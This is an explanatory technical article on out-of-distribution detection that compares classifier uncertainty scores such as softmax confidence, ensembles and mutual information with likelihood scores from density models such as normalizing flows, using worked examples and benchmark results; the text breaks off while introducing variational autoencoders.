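# Uncertainty-based and likelihood-based out-of-distribution detection: what each score responds to and why they differ

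## The detection task and the two kinds of score

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. The task exists because most models have no way to decline an input. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs outputs a probability for each animal, and the two sum to one for any picture, even a photograph of an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use this example to point out that an airplane may happen to contain features that separate cats from dogs, in which case the classifier confidently assigns it to one of them.

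Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution describes a source of images rather than a single image, so a detector has to compare two distributions with only one draw from the new one, as *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) observes. Where the two distributions overlap, some inputs could have come from either, and no detector can sort those without error. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, avoids this problem with a stricter definition, under which a distribution counts as OOD only if practically all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. By this definition, cars are OOD for a data set of animals, but images from a hospital's new scanner are not if half of them could pass for images from the old one.

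### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector computes one number for each input, called the score, and compares it with a threshold. Here, a high score means a suspicious input (some methods use the opposite convention, which changes only the sign). The detector can wrongly flag a photograph of a cat or wrongly accept one of an airplane. Raising the threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common.

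Suppose the score is one minus the larger of the classifier's two probabilities, so that it runs from 0 to 0.5. Four photographs of pets score 0.01, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.40. The last shows a blurred animal that could belong to either class. Three photographs of airplanes score 0.02, 0.30 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector accepts three of the four pets and flags two of the three airplanes.

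AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares scores without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold moves. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes the area under it as the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input above a random ID one. The example has twelve airplane-pet pairs. The airplane at 0.45 ranks above all four pets, the one at 0.30 above three, and the one at 0.02 above one. The score therefore ranks eight of the twelve pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 67%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

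FPR95 instead fixes the threshold so that 95 of 100 pet photographs pass, and measures the share of airplanes that pass with them. If 60 of 200 airplanes pass, FPR95 is 30%. A perfect score gives 0%, and a score with no information gives 95%. Li and colleagues compute the measure this way. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their measure of nearly the same name is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. The two figures can differ a good deal for the same detector, so anyone comparing them across papers has to check which is meant, whereas AUROC is the same under both conventions.

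A detector with a high AUROC can still make bad mistakes on individual inputs. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then tested it on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. The score was the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the ten digits, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.97. Yet some clothing images had very low entropy, meaning the network classified them as digits with near certainty, and some malformed digits had high entropy.

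### What can change in an input

Semantic shift is a change in the features that determine the label, such as those that distinguish an airplane from a cat. It typically occurs when a class appears that was absent from training. Background shift, which many papers call covariate shift, is a change in any other features, such as style, source, lighting or image noise.

For images, the airplane is a semantic shift. Valdenegro-Toro gives a good example of the other kind, in which the training set holds photographs of dogs and the test set holds drawings of dogs. For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) contrasts film reviews with book reviews. Words of praise ("best", "beautifully") stay much the same while "book" replaces "movie", so this is a background shift for a classifier of positive and negative reviews. The paper's example of a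 semantic shift is a flight-booking dialogue system that receives a request for meal vouchers. Real data often shift in both ways at once, and the shift is then classified by whichever change dominates.

OOD inputs are called near if they resemble the training data and far if they don't. In the standard image example, the training data are CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck. CIFAR-100, which has photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, is near, and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers, is far. For the flight-booking system, the meal voucher is near and a page from a cookery book would be far. The split is not always based on resemblance. For ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which other images were close in meaning, so they sorted the test sets by how well existing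 detectors performed on them and called the harder ones near. Detectors therefore do worse on that benchmark's near OOD data by construction.

### Detecting a change and coping with it

Zhang and colleagues hold that a detector should not flag a drawing of a dog, because the picture still shows a dog and a good classifier should label it "dog". In their terms, it remains ID. Valdenegro-Toro, however, counts dogs that look very different from those in the training set as OOD, even if they differ only in breed. Whether a detector is right to flag such an image therefore depends on the convention used. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that most work aims to detect semantic shift, but they allow that a cautious designer may want a model to reject anything that departs from the training data, for example in medical imaging.

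The disagreement arises because generalization aims to give the right answer on changed inputs, while detection aims to notice the change so that the system can do something other than answer. Yang and colleagues mention a food classifier that should refuse a selfie and a self-driving car that should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike any in its training. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes a factory camera that cannot tell dust from an impurity, where more labels will not help the model but a person can turn the part over and look again. This input is more ambiguous than unfamiliar, but the remedy is also to ask a person.

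Detection alone is a poor substitute for generalization. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) remarks that a language model that flags every unfamiliar legal question avoids false confidence but is of little use. A shift in the data also does not always reduce accuracy. Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on short film reviews, where it was right 93.8% of the time. It was right 94.4% of the time on Yelp reviews of businesses, which it had never seen, so a detector that rejected those reviews would have discarded mostly correct answers. But when a classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another was given sentences from another data set, its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%, and a warning would have been useful. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vehicle system that needs one kind of detector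 to flag a bicycle as an unknown category, and another to flag night-time, when the categories are familiar but performance may drop.

### Modelling labels and modelling inputs

A classifier models p(y|x), the probability of each label y given an input x. These probabilities sum to one for every x, and they don't measure how common or strange x is. An uncertainty score is any score computed from these probabilities, whether they come from one model or several. The simplest is softmax confidence, the largest of the probabilities, where softmax is the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities.

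A generative model of the inputs describes p(x) instead. Here the total of one spreads over all possible inputs, so that a high density in one place has to come at the expense of other places. Training such a model takes no labels. The likelihood score of an input is log p(x), and a low value marks the input as suspicious. The two distributions are complementary parts of a whole, since the joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as

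p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x).

The scores can disagree in both directions because p(y|x) and p(x) are separate factors. A blurred pet photo of a kind common in the training set has an ambiguous label but, under an accurate model, an ordinary density. The airplane may have an unambiguous but wrong label and a density that should be tiny. According to Choi and colleagues, p(x) should be used to decide whether x belongs in the classifier at all, before considering how far to trust p(y|x).

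Both kinds of score can also be computed from features instead of raw pixels or words. A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An encoder is a network, or the earlier part of one, that turns an input into features, which are a vector of numbers usually taken from a late layer. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an encoder may reduce it to a few hundred. In a classifier, the last layer computes a raw output for each class from the features, and softmax converts these outputs into label probabilities. The label probabilities therefore can't reflect anything the encoder discards. A feature density is a density fitted to the features of the training data, or a distance measured from them.

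### Two choices that are easy to confuse

The contrast between "uncertainty" and "likelihood" involves two choices, though writers often treat it as one. The first is whether to model labels or inputs. The second is whether to account for uncertainty about the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, and more data of the same kind would not help. For example, two classifiers that both fit the training photographs might each give 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog" for the blurred pet. For another picture, one might give 100% to "cat" and the other 100% to "dog". The average prediction is 50–50 for both pictures, but the uncertainty is aleatoric for the first, where both classifiers give split predictions, and epistemic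 for the second, where their predictions conflict. Softmax confidence from a single classifier is still an uncertainty score, but it does not isolate epistemic uncertainty because it does not compare predictions across models.

The same step is open to anyone who models inputs. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, write the joint distribution so that each factor has its own average over parameters. In slightly simplified notation, with D for the training data,

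p(x|D) = ∫ p(x|φ) p(φ|D) dφ and p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ.

The parameters φ belong to the generative model and θ to the classifier. Each integral weights every parameter setting by its plausibility given the data. In practice, an ensemble, which is a handful of separately trained models, can approximate the integral. Choi and colleagues did this with generative models. Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, used a single generative model and drew many versions of the part that turns a compressed code back into an image. All four combinations therefore exist.

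| The model describes | One setting of the parameters | Many plausible settings |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, given the input | Softmax confidence or entropy from one classifier | Averaged predictions of several classifiers, or their disagreement |
| Inputs | log p(x) from one generative model | log p(x) from several generative models, with their disagreement (Choi and colleagues; Glazunov and Zarras) |

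According to *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026), users routinely treat OOD scores as estimates of uncertainty and use them to decide when a system should abstain, although a score that detects OOD inputs well can still be a harmful substitute for an uncertainty estimate. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well each separated ID from OOD images, and again by how well its epistemic estimate identified the inputs where the predictor did worse than the best possible predictor would. On CIFAR-10 images with about fifty human labels each, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near OOD data and 0.04 for far OOD data, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On photographs of faces with several guesses at each person's age, it was 0.64 and 0.47. So detection performance partly predicts the quality of a method's epistemic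 uncertainty estimates on some data but barely predicts it on other data.

Those who favour uncertainty scores argue that an unfamiliar input should make a classifier spread its probability across classes, or make several classifiers disagree, and that users care about whether the label is reliable. Those who favour the likelihood, following a 1994 proposal by Christopher Bishop, argue that the question concerns the inputs and that p(x) describes them. A third group also uses density but computes it on learned features, where differences in content should matter more than differences between pixels. Aldomà and colleagues want to use both factors of the joint distribution because neither can replace the other. Li and colleagues reject the premise these proposals share, arguing that an uncertain label, an unusual feature vector or a low density is not evidence that an input came from a different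 distribution.

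## The case for using a classifier's uncertainty

People who rely on a classifier mostly want to know whether they can trust the label it has just produced, and they care where the input came from only if it affects that. Supporters of uncertainty scores conclude that a detector should respond only to what affects the prediction. Suppose a hospital's new scanner produces slightly brighter images, but the brightness changes neither the classifier's label probabilities nor the correct diagnosis. The classifier is then as accurate as before, and a detector that flags every new image only creates unnecessary work. An uncertainty score would stay the same, because it depends only on the label probabilities. Such harmless changes do occur, as with the sentiment classifier that was as accurate on Yelp reviews as on film reviews.

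The argument fails if the correct label changes but the uncertainty score does not, as when an airplane produces the features of a cat. The argument therefore relies on a principle and on the empirical claim that unfamiliar inputs that cause a classifier to make errors usually also change its label probabilities.

### Softmax confidence and entropy

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this claim with the simplest score available, softmax confidence. In terms of the network's raw outputs z_k, called logits, the probability of class k is

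p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The score requires no extra training and only one standard forward pass through the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to detect both misclassified test inputs and inputs from other data sets. For misclassified inputs, the AUROC was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. In OOD detection, it was 95% for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes and 85% for separating handwritten digits from printed letters.

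The probabilities themselves were much too high. The digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, which contains no digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential function, which turns modest differences between logits into near certainty. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give a top probability of 88%, and logits of 5 and 0 give 99.3%. The AUROC on noise was still 90%, because confidence tended to be even higher on real digits. A user therefore can't read 91% as the chance that the label is right, but can learn something by comparing it with the usual confidence on ID inputs.

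Results on text varied more. The AUROC was 75% when the OOD inputs were newsgroup posts on subjects absent from training. It was only 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as unusually close to the training data. That is a poor result for detecting a text's source, but whether it is also poor for deciding when to trust the tagger's labels depends on how often the tagger was right on weblogs.

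*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this work with showing that a model of p(y|x) can detect OOD inputs without a model of p(x). The survey also calls softmax confidence a baseline that later methods did not easily beat.

Softmax confidence uses only one of the probabilities. Predictive entropy uses them all:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

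With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally probable. With two classes, entropy and confidence rank inputs identically. With three, the rankings can differ. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.040 nats. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score equal to log K minus the entropy. Its AUROCs closely tracked those of softmax confidence, so the choice between them seems to matter little in practice.

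### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A single network's 50–50 prediction could reflect either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Distinguishing the two requires several networks that all fit the training data.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave a recipe for estimating a classifier's uncertainty. Several copies of one architecture (five by default) are trained separately on the whole training set, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the examples. The training loss should be a proper scoring rule, such as the usual classification loss, whose expected value is best when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The ensemble classifies a new input by averaging the copies' predicted probabilities. An optional step is to train on slightly perturbed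 inputs as well, which helped on some data sets. Older ensemble methods gave each member a different random sample of the data, but such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed, is an alternative that takes less compute because it needs only one trained network. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations in the network to zero at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so repeated passes over the same input give different predictions. The method treats these as if they came from different networks.

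Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout by training on handwritten digits and testing on letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose much faster as they added ensemble members than as they added dropout passes, and some letters still had an entropy near zero under dropout. The same happened with networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. On a mixture of digits and letters, where any digit predicted for a letter is wrong, dropout's accuracy was low even among its most confident predictions, while the ensemble's was much higher.

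The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1. Presumably they had all learned to recognise a vertical stroke. Adding more members that had learned the same thing would not reveal the mistake, because averaging helps only if the members make different mistakes.

### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts. Write p_m for the prediction of member m and p̄ for the average of the M members' predictions. Then

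H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I.

The term on the left is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual predictions, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each member's prediction and the average, so it is zero exactly when all members make the same prediction. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, use the same formula for dropout passes, ensemble members and any other way of sampling plausible networks.

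If two ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the aleatoric part is 0.325 and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.368. One way to interpret the epistemic part is to imagine picking a member at random and drawing a label from its prediction. Both labels are equally likely if we don't know which member was picked. Once we know, one label has a probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls by 0.368 nats. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the total is still 0.693 nats, but all of it is aleatoric, because knowing which member was picked doesn't change the label's probabilities.

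| Members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |

A detector that uses total entropy gives the first two inputs the same score, while one that uses mutual information flags the first and accepts the second. An OOD detector should accept the second if it is a blurred photograph of a kind of pet in the training data.

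Mutual information is one of several ways to measure disagreement. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, show that each proper scoring rule yields its own split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The logarithmic loss gives the entropies above. For the last row, the Brier score, which is based on squared differences between probabilities, gives an epistemic part of 0.045. The zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top class is right, gives zero, because both members prefer the first class and differ only in how strongly.

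Hofman and colleagues tested the three measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100, photographs of places and house numbers as OOD data. They obtained multiple predictions from an ensemble of five networks, from dropout, and from a Laplace approximation, which samples plausible values for the last layer's weights around the trained ones. Mutual information had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of method and OOD dataset. With the ensemble and CIFAR-100 it reached 86.0%, against 85.2% for the Brier version and 76.2% for the zero-one version. Its lead over the Brier version was never more than 1.3 points, and with only three runs per method the smallest leads could be chance. The zero-one version was clearly worse, by 4 to 13 points. Hofman and colleagues suggest that mutual information does well because the logarithmic loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, and they caution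 that another kind of shift could produce another ranking. The experiment compares epistemic measures only with one another, so it doesn't show how much an ensemble gains by using mutual information in place of its total entropy.

### Why the networks should disagree

Training constrains a network's predictions much more where there are training examples than elsewhere. Henning illustrates this with a model that learns steering angles from recordings of human drivers. Many hypotheses agree on how to steer on the road but differ off it, where there are no recordings to distinguish them. If an ensemble contains a varied sample of such hypotheses, its members should agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, but networks can also agree confidently on inputs very far from the training data.

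Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether random starting weights are enough to produce this variety. They trained networks from different starting points and measured the fraction of images on which two networks chose different labels. They also made variants of a single trained network, through dropout and random changes to its weights. The variants' predictions stayed close to the original's. Networks from different starting points differed far more, even though they were about equally accurate. The gap was wider for harder data sets and stronger networks. Training moves a network's weights downhill on a surface whose height is the training loss. This surface has many valleys, and the paper's explanation is that an ensemble samples several of them while dropout explores only one.

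However, *Deep Ensembles* largely measures disagreement on images from the familiar data set. It doesn't follow that the members disagree more on unfamiliar images, because that depends on which features they have learned. Suppose every dog in the training photographs stands on grass and every cat sits indoors. Five networks with quite different weights could all learn to tell grass from furniture, and then agree that a cow in a meadow is a dog.

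*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment that trained networks with different starting weights on artificial data. When several equally simple features predicted the label, the networks relied on different ones. When one feature was simpler than the rest, every network relied on it, even though it was noisier and less predictive, and they all learned essentially the same decision boundary. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) argues that changing the starting weights, the order of the data, the training settings or even the architecture does not prevent this convergence. It therefore adds a training penalty when two models respond similarly to changes in the input. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains models to agree on the training distribution and disagree on OOD data.

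Members can also fail to differ because they share parts. To save compute, an ensemble may use one encoder for all its members and vary only what comes after it. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) argues that such members can disagree about how much weight to give a feature but not about which features to learn. If the shared encoder cannot represent an unfamiliar input, the members will not show the disagreement that would reveal it, and OOD detection should be weak.

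Dropout has a different problem. Epistemic uncertainty should be larger when there is less training data, but when *BatchEnsemble* (2020) tested this by training on all, half and a fifth of CIFAR-10, dropout's predictions were equally diverse in all three cases. The paper calls this a significant flaw. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already questioned dropout on related grounds, because any sensible approximation to the distribution over plausible networks has to depend on the data, but engineers often fix the dropout rate without using the data.

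### The probly benchmark

The broadest recent test is in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package for uncertainty methods and a benchmark of 23 of them. For ImageNet, all methods start from the same pretrained ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The near OOD sets are SSB-hard, which contains other ImageNet categories that are easy to confuse with the thousand in the training set, and NINCO, whose images people inspected one by one to make sure none showed a training class. The far sets are iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and Textures (close-ups of surfaces). For CIFAR-10, the networks are trained from scratch, the near set is CIFAR-100, and the far sets show digits, house numbers, textures and places. The benchmark scores each method by the epistemic measure its inventors proposed, where there is one, and averages over three runs.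 The table gives the AUROC for a selection of methods, in per cent.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.7 | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 78.8 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 91.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.3 | 78.0 | 83.8 | 89.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Shared encoder, separate last layers | 68.1 | 73.3 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
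| Credal wrapper | 80.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.2 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 80.6 | 82.7 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| Evidential deep learning | 73.5 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Posterior Network | 54.7 | 56.4 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The deep ensemble beats the single network in every column, while dropout beats it in only one, by a tenth of a point. This fits the account of Fort and colleagues. The ensemble that shares an encoder does worst on CIFAR-10, where its score is no better than chance, as expected from the argument about shared features. There may also be a simpler reason. If only the last layer varies, training may bring every member to almost the same solution, so that they hardly disagree. Its members do rarely disagree about the top class.

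The ensemble gains only 0.6 points over the single network on the near ImageNet sets, and training takes roughly 25 hours instead of three. Its ten members all start from the same pretrained weights, so they may be less varied than networks with independent starts. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a single network's logits by one number chosen on held-out data, does slightly better than the ensemble on those sets. The ensemble's performance also differs greatly between the two near sets, with 71.7% on SSB-hard and 84.9% on NINCO. The NINCO result is higher than its result on either of the far sets.

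The methods that lead the benchmark are credal, meaning they represent uncertainty as a set of label distributions. The credal wrapper uses the same trained networks as the deep ensemble, so the two differ only in what they compute from the predictions. For each class, the wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that any network in the ensemble assigns. It then finds the largest and smallest entropy among all label distributions within those limits and takes the difference.

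For the two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), this gives 0.368, the same as mutual information. If nine of ten members predict (0.9, 0.1) and one predicts (0.1, 0.9), mutual information falls to 0.146, because the one member has little effect on the average. The credal measure remains 0.368, so one member that disagrees is enough to flag the input. This sensitivity may explain the wrapper's lead, though the benchmark does not isolate the cause. The method based on relative likelihood instead increases variety during training, by starting members with strong biases toward different classes.

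Detection performance therefore depends on how disagreement is measured as well as how it is produced. When Hofman and colleagues replaced mutual information with the zero-one measure, the same deep ensemble's AUROC on CIFAR-100 dropped from 90.1% to 79.9%. The zero-one measure is zero whenever all members choose the same class, which they do for most inputs, both ID and OOD.

The two evidential models, evidential deep learning and the Posterior Network, score below the plain single network in every column. Evidential deep learning trains one network to output an amount of evidence for each class, and low total evidence counts as high epistemic uncertainty. The Posterior Network works similarly but derives the evidence from feature densities. Hofman and colleagues connect the poor results with earlier criticism that such models don't represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully, but they don't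 establish the cause. One plausible reason is that training labels give only the correct class, so training has no target for how uncertain the network should be. The Posterior Network's collapse on ImageNet may also result from the benchmark reducing each image to only 16 features for a thousand classes.

### Rejecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs

All of these AUROCs measure how well a score separates data sets, but the case for uncertainty began with whether a prediction can be trusted. Selective prediction tests this directly. The system declines to answer on the inputs with the highest scores, and the evaluator measures its accuracy on the rest as the share of declined inputs grows. On ImageNet, the area under this accuracy curve was 0.927 for the single network in the probly benchmark and 0.935 for the deep ensemble. One network's label probabilities are therefore almost as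 useful as the ensemble for avoiding errors on familiar data.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier also prove which score is best for deciding which inputs to decline. To minimise the loss on the inputs that remain, a system should first decline those with the largest expected loss, which means ranking inputs by total uncertainty under the user's chosen loss. If all errors count equally, that score is one minus the largest class probability after averaging the predictions of several models. Ranking by it is therefore the same as ranking by softmax confidence, computed from several models instead of one. In a test on forest-cover data, this ranking gave an average error of 0.204 across rejection levels, compared with 0.276 for mutual information.

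Someone who wants trustworthy labels should reject the blurred pet, because its label has an even chance of being wrong. On an OOD benchmark, that rejection counts as a false alarm, since the photograph came from the training distribution. Mutual information is therefore the better score for the benchmark, but this user needs total uncertainty. A user who chooses the score that does best on the benchmark may keep many familiar inputs that are too ambiguous to classify.

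Some errors are also more harmful than others, which entropy and mutual information both ignore. Toure and Stephens give the example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease in which missing a severe case can lead to blindness, while a false alarm leads only to another examination. They divide mutual information among the classes. Each class's share is approximately the variance of its predicted probability across sampled networks, divided by twice its average probability. On photographs of the retina, they deferred cases to a doctor when the severe grades' share was high. The rate at which the remaining severe cases were labeled safe, averaged over different amounts of deferral, was 34.7% lower than with mutual information alone.

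## The case for using the likelihood of the input

To call an input out-of-distribution is to make a claim about where it came from. Supporters of likelihood scores conclude that a detector should model the source of the inputs, which a classifier does not do. Bayes' theorem shows what a classifier leaves out. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, writes the probability of class C_k as

P(C_k|x) = p(x|C_k) P(C_k) / p(x).

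Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a photograph has a density of 0.3 among cats and 0.1 among dogs. Then p(x) is 0.2, and the probability of "cat" is 75%. A second picture has densities a million times lower in both classes, so its p(x) is also a million times lower. The probability of "cat" is still 75%, because dividing by p(x) cancels the factor of a million that marks the second picture as unusual.

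### Rejecting inputs of low density

Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, addressed companies' reluctance to use neural networks in industry because nobody could show that the outputs would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error and used a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines to test a procedure for measuring novelty. Later researchers took up a version that fits a density model to the training inputs and does not classify any new input whose density falls below a threshold. The intuition, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues explain in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), is that the classifier probably had too few training examples in a low-density region to learn a reliable decision there.

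This rule complements the older one of rejecting inputs whose largest class probability is low. Bishop recommends the older rule for regions where the classes overlap, and treats the input distribution as a separate influence on how reliable a prediction is.

Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, had already built a detector of this kind for the large antennas that track spacecraft. A neural network classified sensor readings every four seconds as normal or as one of three known faults. Thousands of other faults were possible, each of them rare, and the network could only assign them to one of its four classes. Smyth added a fifth state, "unknown", and a density model of the readings. Bayes' theorem then gives

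P(unknown|x) = p(x|unknown) P(unknown) / [p(x|unknown) P(unknown) + p(x|known) P(known)].

Nobody can fit p(x|unknown) to data, so Smyth made it flat over the range of possible readings. The probability of "unknown" then depends on the reading only through p(x|known), and rises as that density falls. If the flat density is 0.1 and the prior probability of an unknown state is 1%, a reading with p(x|known) = 0.5 has a 0.2% probability of being unknown, and one with p(x|known) = 0.0005 has a 67% probability. Rejecting inputs of low density is therefore the right policy if unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. Smyth concedes that choosing a density for data of unknown origin is "basically ill-posed", but anyone who sets a threshold on p(x) implicitly assumes the same flat density.

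During a test on an antenna in California, the detector reported an unknown state between the eighth and tenth minutes. Smyth later found large disturbances of unknown origin in the sensor data. Without the density model, the network also detected an abnormality but classified it as one of the known faults. In further tests, Smyth left some known faults out of the network's training, and the full detector classified all of them as unknown. These demonstrations cover only one kind of machine and don't establish an error rate.

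The density model used only two of the twelve available features, because density models of the time needed far more data as the number of features grew. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features. Parzen windows, a classical method, place a small bump of density around each sample and average the bumps. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) shows that even in a small-scale example, this method would need an infeasible number of samples to come close to a model's true log-likelihood. Nobody could seriously try Bishop's proposal on images until neural generative models were available.

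### What supporters claim for it

A density model needs no class labels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandraus and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of microscope images of tissue, which only experts can annotate. Without annotations, one cannot train a classifier to produce an uncertainty score, but one can still fit a density to images of healthy tissue and treat tumours as OOD. This requires knowing that the training images are healthy, but not labelling what each one shows.

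The likelihood score also doesn't depend on a task. A hospital could use one density model to screen the inputs of several classifiers, including ones it has not built yet, whereas an uncertainty score depends on a particular set of classes.

Supporters also value the score's sensitivity to the whole input. The density of an image depends on all 3,072 numbers, including details that a classifier's encoder would discard, so the likelihood may drop for the new scanner's brighter images. If critics object that this causes false alarms, supporters can reply that the hospital doesn't know in advance which changes are harmless. The drawback of this sensitivity, as Smyth points out, is that a generative model has to describe much more than the boundary between classes, so it uses its data less efficiently.

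### How generative models compute log p(x)

An autoregressive model puts the parts of an input in order and predicts each from those before it. By the chain rule of probability,

log p(x) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

For text, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For images, they are colour values, which well-known models such as PixelCNN predict one at a time. If a model gives three successive values probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the probability of all three together is their product, 1/64. The calculation is exact, but an image takes thousands of predictions.

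A normalizing flow transforms x into a vector z of the same length through an invertible function f. Training shapes f so that the transformed data follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the original input:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The latent-density term, log p_z(f(x)), measures how probable the transformed point is under the Gaussian. The volume term, log |det ∂f/∂x|, measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. In one dimension, the determinant is the slope of f.

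If f(x) = log x for positive x, its slope is 1/x. At x = 1, z is 0, where the Gaussian density peaks at 0.399. The slope is 1, so p(x) is also 0.399. At x = 0.5, z is −0.693 and the Gaussian density is 0.314, but the slope is 2, so p(x) is 0.627.

| x | z | Latent-density term | Volume term | log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.919 | 0 | −0.919 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −1.159 | 0.693 | −0.466 |

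The point at 0.5 has the higher density, even though it lands further from the Gaussian's centre, because an interval of width 0.01 around it stretches to 0.02 and so covers twice as much of the Gaussian.

For an image, computing the determinant of an arbitrary function would be far too slow, so designers build flows from layers whose determinants are quick to compute. Nalisnick and colleagues describe the most common kind, the affine coupling layer. It splits the vector in half and copies one half unchanged. Neural networks use the copied half to compute a scale and a shift for each number in the other half. The output includes the copied half, so anyone who has it can recompute the scales and shifts and undo them. The volume term is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Reordering the numbers between layers ensures that all of them eventually change. Some flows use only shifts, so their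 volume term is zero everywhere. Unlike an encoder, a flow cannot map two different images to the same z, because every layer is invertible.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, assumes that each input arises from a short code z. A decoder network gives p(x|z), and the likelihood is its average over all possible codes, which is too expensive to compute. A second network therefore proposes a distribution q(z|x) of codes that could have produced x, which yields a lower bound:

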